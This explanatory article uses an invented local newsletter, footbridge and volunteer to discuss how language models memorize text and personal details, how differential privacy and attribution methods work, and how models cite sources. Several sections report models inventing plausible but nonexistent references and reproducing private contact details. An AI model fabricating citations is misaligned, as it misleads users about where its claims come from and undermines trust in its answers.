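A model that reproduces the article's paragraphs, rather than just telling a user that the footbridge opened on 14 May 1911, also copies the writer's choice of words. Copyright can protect that wording, though it generally doesn't protect the fact.

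In the United States, a memorized text can raise two copyright questions apart from whether the developer was allowed to train on it. As Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a model that has memorized much of a work may count as a copy, and so may a passage it outputs. Whether the model is a copy matters most for open-weight models, because the developer distributes the weights. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could in principle include a model.

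The same study tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. These are among the most copied books in the world, so this result is weak evidence about a local newsletter. But the study shows that an average across many texts can't settle a dispute over one of them. If the society complained that a model had copied its article, it would need to test the model on that article and on similar articles the model had not seen.

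### Private details on a single page

Suppose the same issue of the newsletter thanks a volunteer by name, mentions her recent operation and prints her home telephone number. The volunteer, like the bridge, is fictional. No other page gives these details, so a model that reproduced them would disclose facts about a private person that few people outside the society could have known.

Tests for 50-token passages are a poor guide to this risk, because a telephone number has only a few tokens. Shorter tests can mistake invented details for memorized ones, since a model can easily make up a number or an email address that looks real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only details that researchers can find in the training data. Across 5,000 replies from GPT-J, an older open model, it found an average of 374 different email addresses that also appear in a collection of company emails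 in the model's training data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts that GPT-2, an even earlier model, could also reproduce personal contact details.

People still have an interest in where their personal details go after they are published. Wei and colleagues note that people still expect some privacy when a developer trains a model on their public information, and that European law gives them rights to see, correct and erase their personal data. The society could delete the volunteer's number from its website in a minute, but that wouldn't change the weights of a model already trained on the page.

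The footbridge's date and the volunteer's telephone number might be equally rare in the training data, yet a model should treat them differently. Absence from other sources is a reason to share the date, which is useful to strangers and harms nobody, but a reason to withhold the number, which the volunteer gave to the society's members. A model can make this distinction by recognising the kind of information involved, such as a private person's health or home address, without knowing how many sources it had. It should also withhold such details when it is only guessing, because an invented illness or a stranger's telephone number could also do harm.

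### A guarantee for each training example

Even if a model refuses to give the number, its weights may still contain it, and someone might find a way to extract it. Differential privacy is applied earlier, during training, and limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model.

Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one example. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

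P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same inequality must hold with D and D′ exchanged. Here exp(ε) is e raised to the power ε. A smaller ε allows the example less influence, and δ loosens the bound slightly. The guarantee also covers anything a user later does with the model, such as asking it a question.

Developers usually achieve this by computing a separate gradient for each example during training, shortening any that exceeds a fixed length, adding the gradients together and then adding random noise. Patterns common to many examples add up and stand out from the noise, while the noise mostly hides the contribution of any single example.

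*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained this way for all of pretraining. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to a single sequence, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

Suppose that, without the sequence containing the volunteer's number, the model would give that number in reply to a certain question with a probability of one in a million. With the sequence included, the probability is at most

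exp(2) × 0.000001 + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 7.4 in a million. If k sequences carry the number, the limit becomes

exp(kε) × p + δ × (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1)

where p is the probability without any of them. For two sequences, this is about 55 in a million. For seven, it is more than 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training mixture, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate example, so if Google's developers had judged the newsletter to be high-quality and repeated it seven times, the volunteer would have had no meaningful guarantee.

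### What the protection costs

The same mathematics applies to the volunteer's number and the footbridge's date. If a model trained without the newsletter had a 1 in 73,000 chance of guessing the right day, one sequence could raise that to at most about 1 in 9,900. In *VaultGemma*, a summary for general readers, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

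Differential privacy also weakens recall of common knowledge. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8%. Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a model trained this way tends to invent the facts it hasn't learned rather than omit them. They had models write encyclopedia articles and automatically checked each claim against the real article. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the articles and VaultGemma's probably included them.

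This is partly because noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, a pretrained copy learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, not even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. These counts don't apply directly to VaultGemma, which did learn some facts with a much stricter ε, probably because its huge batches made the noise proportionally smaller.

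Developers who want to prevent only word-for-word copying can use a less demanding method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training signal so that the model never trains on the complete wording. The two Apertus models were trained this way, and neither showed memorization of inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures. But the method doesn't guarantee protection for a short private detail, which a model can still learn if the detail's tokens are included in the training signal.

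### Why VaultGemma can still recite some text

Google tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50. Google detected no exact or approximate memorization. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, showed some memorization on the same test.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue that a random sample consists mostly of text that appeared once, which language models almost never memorize. So they selected 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained similarly but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%.

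Five copies would not be enough for repetition, the obvious explanation, to account for this. For a long passage that a model has almost no chance of guessing, the formula for several sequences gives a limit of about 4 in 10 million with five. At that rate, a test of 14,460 such passages would probably find none. The limit rises to about 0.8% with 10 sequences, 46% with 12, and more than 100% with 13.

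If Google's guarantee is sound, the passages that VaultGemma completed must have been partly predictable or have appeared in many more than five training sequences. Predictability can't explain at least one case, in which the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code computed from a file. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the model almost certainly trained on that hash in ten or more sequences. This is plausible because its 13-trillion-token training mixture is far larger than the Pile and repeats some documents. But nobody outside Google can count the copies, and Diwan and colleagues didn't test similar unseen passages, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.6% is due to memorization.

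Diwan and colleagues also examined 200 replies to requests for contact details and found two that matched real people. One gave a council employee's full name and correct employer. The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, since they couldn't check the training data. A model could combine a common name with a large employer by chance, or learn the pairing from many public pages.

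These results are compatible with the guarantee, because it protects sequences, not people. If a dozen websites reposted the newsletter, the volunteer's number would still have one origin, but a dozen sequences would contain it and the guarantee would offer almost no protection. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom. Web text rarely comes with that information, and a newsletter written by one person often contains details about another.

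## Finding the document behind an answer

When a model gives 14 May 1911 as the date the Harrow Lane footbridge opened, its developer may want to know which training document the date came from. Training data attribution is a set of methods for working this out. These methods use the training data and usually the model's weights, so they don't depend on what the model writes about where it learned a fact.

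### Retraining without the document

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the newsletter and repeat the question. If the new model no longer gives the date, the original model probably learned it from the newsletter. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) calls the effect of removing a document the gold standard for defining its influence.

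The test gives the clearest result for a fact that comes from a single document. If fifty websites had reposted the article, the model could still learn the date from the other fifty copies after any one was removed, so none of them would appear to matter. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists such group effects among the things that removing one document at a time can miss. When only one document contains the date, a model trained without it is very unlikely to guess the date.

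Someone still has to check that only one document contains the fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing the documents relevant to a fact and retraining made models less likely to learn it but didn't always stop them from learning it. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed every Persian sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, and the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. They suspect that it connected names across neighbouring sentences, though it might also have carried some facts over from English. A filter like this would miss a parish council page that names the footbridge in one sentence and gives the date in the next.

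Retraining also changes some answers by chance. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers chose 50 facts that a fine-tuned model answered correctly, then repeated the fine-tuning eight times on the same data with different random seeds. The new models got an average of 86% of the facts right. So if a single model retrained without the newsletter fails to give the footbridge's date, that is only weak evidence that the newsletter was the source. A developer would need to compare several models trained with the newsletter to several trained without it.

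In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran such a comparison for individual passages. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters. In 24 of them, they inserted a 194-token passage into one update near the start of training, and left the other eight alone. The 24 models learned the passage from that one exposure and then lost it. By the end of training, the insertion had no measurable effect on the loss on held-out text, but it had moved the weights by as much as 44% of the distance between models trained from different seeds. One document can evidently shift a model's weights a good deal without leaving a fact that the model can use.

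These runs were tiny. For a model like the largest K2-Horizon, testing one suspected document would mean repeating a run of about 15 trillion tokens, probably several times. A developer with no suspect would need a separate run for each of billions of documents. Banaei and colleagues reran only a late stage of training to measure the effect of one exposure. That takes less compute, but still far too much to do for every question.

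### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show without doing it. They approximate how the loss on an answer would change if one training document counted slightly less. For a document d and a query q, which consists of a question and the model's answer, the score is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The calculation has three parts:

- The query gradient, ∇L(q), shows how the loss on "14 May 1911", given the question, would change if each weight moved slightly.
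- The document gradient, ∇L(d), shows the same for the loss on the newsletter. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the newsletter also makes the answer more probable.
- The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the contribution of directions in which the rest of the data would pull the weights back.

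Suppose a model has only two weights. The query gradient is (2, 1), the newsletter's gradient is (3, 4) and a bus timetable's is (0, 10). Multiplying each document's gradient by the query's, weight by weight, and adding the products gives both documents a score of 10. Dividing each product by the weight's curvature, which is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, lowers the newsletter's score to 2 × 3/1 + 1 × 4/10 = 6.4 and the timetable's to 1 × 10/10 = 1. The timetable's gradient is large only for the second weight, which the other training data strongly constrains, so removing the timetable would make little difference to the answer.

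The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks rarely reach one. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula usable but change what it estimates. The size of the Hessian is also a problem, because it has a row and a column for every weight. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries.

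EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, handles each layer separately. It replaces the layer's Hessian with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale of the result. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million.

TRAK, another approximation, compresses each gradient into a few thousand numbers using a random projection that roughly preserves how similar the gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also lowers the score of any document whose text the model already predicts well, which matters a lot when other documents resemble the question.

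These methods still have to compute a gradient for every document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents for two models made by Cohere. They used a set of 40 factual questions, and each model had answered half of them wrongly. At least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the correct answer for 55% of the questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model.

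One of those questions asked for the height of the world's tallest mountain, which many documents give. Sampling is much less useful for a fact that comes from a single source. Ruis and colleagues searched 2.5 billion tokens. A random sample of that size would contain only one six-thousandth of the data in a 15-trillion-token run, so it would almost certainly leave out the newsletter.

An influence method also ranks documents for every answer, including an invented one. If the model's answer had been 3 September 1908, some document would still rank first, perhaps an article about another bridge. Someone has to read the document to find out whether it contains the date.

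### Searching the text instead

Searching the training data for text that resembles the answer takes much less computation. BM25, a long-established method for ranking search results, scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. A search for "Harrow Lane footbridge 14 May 1911" would probably put the newsletter at or near the top. But BM25 uses no information from the model, so it would rank the newsletter just as high for a model that had never trained on it.

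OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for exact wording that a model's reply shares with its training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

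For each position in the reply, the program finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens, choosing those that are long or made of uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by relevance to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, the matching and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

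If the model repeated the newsletter's whole sentence about the footbridge, *OLMoTrace* would find the newsletter. A match on "opened on 14 May 1911" alone might instead find a document about a cinema that opened on the same day. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. Exact matching can still help show how many documents contain a phrase, which influence scores don't measure. If only one document contains the full sentence, that is a good sign that the fact comes from a single source, although the search would miss a reworded version elsewhere.

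Text search can also beat more elaborate methods at finding a single source. Berdoz and colleagues developed a method that briefly trains one copy of the model to make the answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but both copies still have to process them all.

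The researchers compared methods by taking one training step on the passages each method ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the model's sentence changed. In a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, their method had a larger effect than BM25 with the top three or more passages. With only the top passage, BM25 did better, changing the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their method. They also retrained a model of literary text without the passages each method chose. Removing the passages chosen by their method raised the loss most, but they tested only four generated sentences.

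### One document or fifty

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, CATT, to find out which features of the training data make attribution fail. They fine-tuned an open model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. In one task, each fact was a made-up function that always returns the same value. Short tutorials, cheat sheets and similar documents each explained one function, and the questions used phrasing that appeared in none of the documents.

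The researchers used 50 functions and varied the number of documents about each from 1 to 50. In some runs, they also added a look-alike for every document. Each look-alike was a single line in the same format as the question, ending in the same answer but about a different function. For the footbridge, a look-alike would be "The Mill Street footbridge opened on 14 May 1911."

The table shows recall. When each fact has one document, recall is the share of questions for which the method ranked the right document first. When each fact has fifty documents, recall is the average share of those fifty that the method placed in its top fifty.

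| Method | One document | Fifty documents | One, with look-alikes | Fifty, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC with two changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Without look-alikes, both TRAK and standard EK-FAC did better with a single source. Compressing the gradients too much caused some of TRAK's collapse. With 126,976 numbers kept per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. With look-alikes, a single source helped little, and neither method ranked the right document first more than 7% of the time.

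The single-document results make finding the newsletter behind the footbridge answer look easier than it is. The researchers kept the total amount of training about the same, so the model trained on a lone document 200 times but on each document in a set of fifty only 4 times. A document repeated 200 times affects the model far more than a newsletter seen once. The methods also had to pick the lone document out of only 50 candidates, or 100 with look-alikes, while a real training set contains billions.

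In a second task, the models had to learn rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues by one of their properties. After 200 passes over a single document per rule, they sorted only 55% of new examples correctly, barely better than chance. Yu and colleagues left this case out of their comparison because the models had learned almost nothing that a method could trace. With 3 to 50 documents per rule, the models learned more, but no standard gradient method had a recall above 0.32, while BM25 found every document.

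### Why the standard scores miss the evidence

Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to how the methods combine the scores of individual tokens. A document's score is normally the average of its token scores, so if the newsletter page has 600 tokens and the date takes up four, the other 596 can easily outweigh the date.

The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then

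∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−ln[p/(1 − p)])

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss, and the right side is the gradient of a different loss, the negative log-odds, multiplied by 1 − p. When the model gives "1911" a probability of 99%, this factor is 0.01, so the token contributes almost nothing to the document's score. The better the model has learned the date, the less the tokens it learned from count toward the score.

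The researchers computed document gradients from the negative log-odds, which removes the factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one example from the sorting task, the right document moved from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. Even with both changes, EK-FAC's average recall on that task was only 0.55.

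The changes also helped EK-FAC with the look-alikes, which had an advantage because they were only about 12 tokens long. TRAK had a further problem because it gives less weight to text the model predicts well. The model had memorised the real documents but not the look-alikes, so TRAK gave the look-alikes roughly twenty times as much weight. Removing that adjustment raised TRAK's recall with one document per fact from 0.01 to 0.85. A model that saw the newsletter once wouldn't have memorised it, so these distortions should be milder for the footbridge, but the signal would also be weaker.

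BM25 did well partly because each function had a unique name, as the footbridge does. It also ranked the documents in seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that produced the EK-FAC scores took about 39 hours on one graphics processor for 5,000 documents and 200 questions. TRAK was the fastest of the gradient methods, at about half an hour per thousand documents. At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data would take about 1.7 million processor-hours.

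### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A document can state a fact without being the reason a model knows it. Yu and colleagues tested this on a collection of 1.56 million short training examples, with annotations showing which examples state which facts. In this collection, 11,522 examples stated the 50 facts chosen for the test, or about 230 per fact. Removing all of these examples and retraining lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by only 9 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples selected using the improved EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, even though these included, on average, only 28% of the annotated examples for each fact.

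Part of the explanation is that EK-FAC also picked examples that teach a general pattern, such as what kind of answer follows a certain kind of question. Removing them lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by about 14 points. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the text that states a fact, and similarly found that the examples influence functions picked were relevant on average but didn't always state the fact.

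In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by changing Italy to Canada. They then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by attribution methods made models repeat the false facts less often than removing those chosen by simpler baselines. Attribution methods therefore seem better at predicting what removing a document would do, while text search is often better at finding a document that states the fact.

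The two aims overlap more for the footbridge. Other newsletters may rank high because a model can learn from them how to announce a bridge opening, but they don't contain this date. An auditor could search the highest-ranked documents for the one that does and ignore the rest. If the fact were widely reported, many documents would contain it, and it would be much harder to decide which of them mattered, for instance in a dispute over credit.

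### Documents on the right subject without the answer

Real collections also contain misleading documents that cover the right subject but lack the fact in question. A history of the Harrow Lane footbridge might describe its ironwork and a repainting in 1974 but omit its opening date. A search for similar text could easily rank this page above the newsletter, which mentions the bridge only briefly.

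In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) included such pages in a test built from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. For each article, they wrote five short questions and made an "anti-document" that kept the topic and most of the wording but changed or deleted the facts needed to answer the questions. They also made paraphrases, and articles on unrelated subjects with the same answers hidden inside. They further trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants, then collected the models' replies to the questions.

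The researchers trained a small neural network to match replies to their source documents. It learned from correct and incorrect pairs of replies and documents, with anti-documents used in some of the incorrect pairs. Its inputs came from the language model's internal states, a text-similarity model, or both. They tested it on articles it hadn't trained on and measured Recall@10, the percentage of replies for which at least one valid source appeared among the ten highest-ranked documents.

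Averaged over the nine models and five ways of asking the questions, Recall@10 was 52.2 for the new method and 37.3 for whichever of eleven text-search methods did best in each case. With plainly worded questions, the new method scored 77.2, compared with 55.7 for the best text search. With indirect questions, which shared fewer words with the article, the scores were only 17.7 and 12.0. Someone who asked when people could first walk across the railway at Harrow Lane might therefore get the right date from the model, but the search could fail to find its source.

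These results don't show how well the method would find a fact's only source. The models had trained on paraphrases and other variants of each article, and finding any valid version counted as a success. The newsletter would have no other versions. Ten candidates are also more useful to an auditor, who can read them all, than to a system that must name one source. With plainly worded questions to Qwen3-8B, one of the largest models tested, the method put a valid source first 59.5% of the time.

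Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but doesn't prove that the document caused it. The ranker learns which replies and documents belong together, and the researchers never remove a document to see whether the answer changes. They recommend their method as an aid for human reviewers and advise against using it to assign legal responsibility automatically.

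### Who can run these tests

Most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch or larger ones fine-tuned on a few thousand documents just before the test. This fine-tuning repeats the documents, and no later training overwrites what the model learned from them. A newsletter that a frontier model trained on once, before trillions of other tokens, would be much harder to trace, but none of these experiments measures how much harder.

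A developer with the training data could use BM25 to narrow billions of documents down to a few hundred, then use EK-FAC to score those for their influence on the answer. For CATT's 4-billion-parameter model, scoring 500 documents took a few hours on one graphics processor, and a frontier model would need more compute. But if BM25 missed the newsletter, EK-FAC wouldn't score it.

Outsiders usually can't do even this, because most developers keep their training data private. *OLMoTrace* relies on the training data that the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its models. The history society could search the web for other pages that give the date, but it couldn't see which pages the developer had collected or which copies had survived deduplication.

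An outsider can still infer a likely source from the answer. If a model with no search tool reliably gives 14 May 1911, and a careful search turns up the date only in the newsletter and its copies, the model very probably trained on one of them. The main weakness is that the developer may have collected a source the outsider can't find, such as a scanned newspaper or a page that has since gone offline.

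## Naming the source from memory or by looking it up

A user who is told that the Harrow Lane footbridge opened on 14 May 1911 may ask where the date came from. The user can't trace the date through the training data, so they depend on what the model tells them. The model can name a source from its weights (an internal citation) or search for a page, read it and cite it (an external citation).

### Why a model can know the date but not the newsletter

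The society's name and the issue number appear at the top of the newsletter, perhaps hundreds of words before the footbridge's date. The newsletter's name seldom comes after the date, so training on the page gives the model almost no practice in producing the name from the date. The page's web address usually isn't in the text.

Developers also pack several documents into one training sequence to make full use of their hardware. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) labelled each document with an identifier and found that packing badly damaged the model's ability to cite. The model linked a document's identifier to facts from other documents in the sequence, until the researchers blocked attention between documents.

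Later training rarely restores the link between a fact and its source. Developers can reward an assistant for a correct date, but they seldom know which pretraining document it came from, so they can't easily reward the model for naming the right document.

Scholarly papers are easier for a model to name from memory because each citation repeats the paper's authors and title, often close to the claim the paper supports. A famous paper's details may therefore appear thousands of times in the training data, while the name of a newsletter that nobody cites appears only on its own pages.

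### How models invent references

A model asked for a source it can't recall often assembles one from parts. In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gave a perfectly formatted reference to a marketing paper that doesn't exist. Some of the authors' names came from one real study, the start of the title from another and the journal from a third.

The same study checked 100 computer science references generated by GPT-4.1. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count. Titles and first authors improved at low citation counts, but co-authors and journals stayed mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Publication years hardly improved, probably because the model estimates them from when the subject was popular. A model could similarly give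 the history society's real name with an invented issue number.

GPT-4.1 had chosen these 100 papers, and half of those it could be checked on had more than about 800 citations. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested obscure papers as well. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. Their error rate is the number of omitted and wrongly added names, divided by the number of distinct names that were either true or generated. If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus someone else, two of the four names are errors (the omitted author and the added name), so the rate is 50%.

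The error rate was above 98% for all three models on papers with no more than two citations, which made up 37% of the 1.9 million papers in the collection. On papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required a list of names and didn't allow "I don't know", so an assistant that is free to decline might invent fewer names.

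Models seem to retain more than these answers suggest. When Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o four lists of authors and asked which was right, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers, after a correction for lucky guesses. They conclude that most of the errors are failures of recall. However, a model could choose correctly by knowing which researchers work on which subjects, without having stored the paper. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, which suggests that such knowledge explains part of the result.

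The internal states of two open models also reflected how well known a paper was. A simple statistical model using Qwen3-32B's internal state just before it began to answer could account for 62% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% using only the wording of the title. A developer might use such a signal to make a model search, or decline to name a source, when a work is obscure.

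In other audits, researchers asked models for whole references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models without search. The share of references that could not be matched to a real work ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The true rates of invention are probably a little lower, since 8 of 75 sampled references that had been classed as invented turned out to exist. Every model did worse when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, tested 13 models on computer science topics and found rates from 14% to 95%.

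None of Naser's models gave a formal citation in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request one. Someone who asks only for the footbridge's date will therefore probably see no source. If they ask a model without a search tool to add one, it may make one up.

Comparing several models' answers is a good way to catch invented references in well-known literature. When at least three of the models Naser tested gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. But the real references were mostly to heavily cited work, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. If one model correctly named the newsletter, the others probably would not, so requiring agreement would discard a true reference along with the false ones.

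Models also favour famous works when they are free to choose what to cite. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose.

Some published papers contain invented references. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.61% of the 2025 papers they checked from major AI and security conferences, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe identified nearly 300 language-processing papers from 2024 and 2025 that each contained at least one invented reference.

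### Training a model to name its sources

Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach a model directly which document each fact came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and stated each fact in only one of them. Each document had an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations, and tested it on the other half.

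When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could usually answer the questions but rarely named the right document, probably because it had tied the identifier to the document as a whole. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers.

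Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. The researchers also tried putting the identifier only at the end of each document and having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This worked reasonably well on short, artificial documents, but a model that has seen a newsletter once can almost never recite it.

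Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to real documents in *CitePretrain*. They continued the pretraining of open models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. They used each document's title as its identifier and compared two main kinds of training.

In passive indexing, they added the title at the end of each stretch of text, so the model could learn the connection only by predicting the title from the words before it. In active indexing, other language models also wrote practice questions and answers of two kinds:

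- From source to fact: the question names a document and asks about something in it. For the footbridge, it might be "According to the society's newsletter for June, when did the Harrow Lane footbridge open?"
- From fact to source: the question doesn't name a document, and the answer combines facts from several related ones and cites the title for each. A question about railway crossings in the district might have an answer that gives the footbridge's date and names the newsletter.

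The clearest tests are RepliQA, which uses the fictional documents, and SciQAG, which uses the scientific papers, because each of their questions has one correct document. The table shows citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that named that document.

| Model | RepliQA, passive | RepliQA, active | SciQAG, passive | SciQAG, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
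| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.4 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.0 | 30.8 | 2.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.9 | 36.2 | 3.6 | 39.3 |

Active indexing raised precision in the main experiments, which used the 3B and 7B Qwen models. The largest gain was 30.2 percentage points, for the 7B model on SciQAG. Practice in going from a fact to its source helped more than practice in going from a source to its facts, and combining the two usually worked best.

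Repeating the documents mainly taught the models to name a document when shown its full text, which is less useful than naming the source of an answer. In a separate test on RepliQA, more passes of passive indexing raised a model's success rate at naming documents from 27.0% to 74.6% when it saw the full text, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the model succeeded 95.2% of the time with the full text and 54.2% with only the question and answer. A model needs varied practice to use what it has stored, as it does to recall the facts themselves.

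GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 for the accuracy of its SciQAG answers and 0.0 for its citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Huang and colleagues restricted their own models to citing titles from a list of those in the collection and couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1. Even so, it shows that a model can know facts well and still be unable to name their sources.

The list of titles prevents a model from inventing a document, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. The 7B model's citations on RepliQA had a precision of 24.4%, so about three in four named a real document other than the correct one, though a few of these may have supported the answer anyway. A user who looked up such a citation for the footbridge would find a real newsletter that might not mention the bridge.

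Titles can also fail to identify a source. If the society called every issue "Newsletter", a reader couldn't tell which issue the model was citing. Huang and colleagues had a language model rename documents that shared a title until each title was unique, but a reader would need the developer's list to find a document under its new name. If deduplication had kept only a news site's repost, the model would learn to cite the news site.

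The practice questions and answers contained about seven times as much text as the original documents, so this training would take even more compute than rewriting every document in five versions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting it to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, which would probably exclude the newsletter.

### Looking the source up

External citation relies on retrieval. A search adds pages to the model's input, and the model reads them, writes an answer and marks which page supports each statement. The model doesn't need to have trained on the newsletter, and the user can open the cited page.

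Some systems answer first and look for sources afterward. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with citing from memory on medical questions. The references GPT-4o gave from memory were well formatted but all dated from before 2018. In the other approach, GPT-4o answered without citations, and a search tool then looked in a medical database for articles to cite for each statement. Of the articles it found, 81% at least partly supported the statement. But GPT-4o hadn't used these articles to produce its answers.

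Search doesn't prevent invented addresses either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses in reports and answers from ten systems with search, which used models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the addresses failed to open. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted pages with an archived copy as real but gone and the other addresses as invented, which gave invention rates of 3 to 13%.

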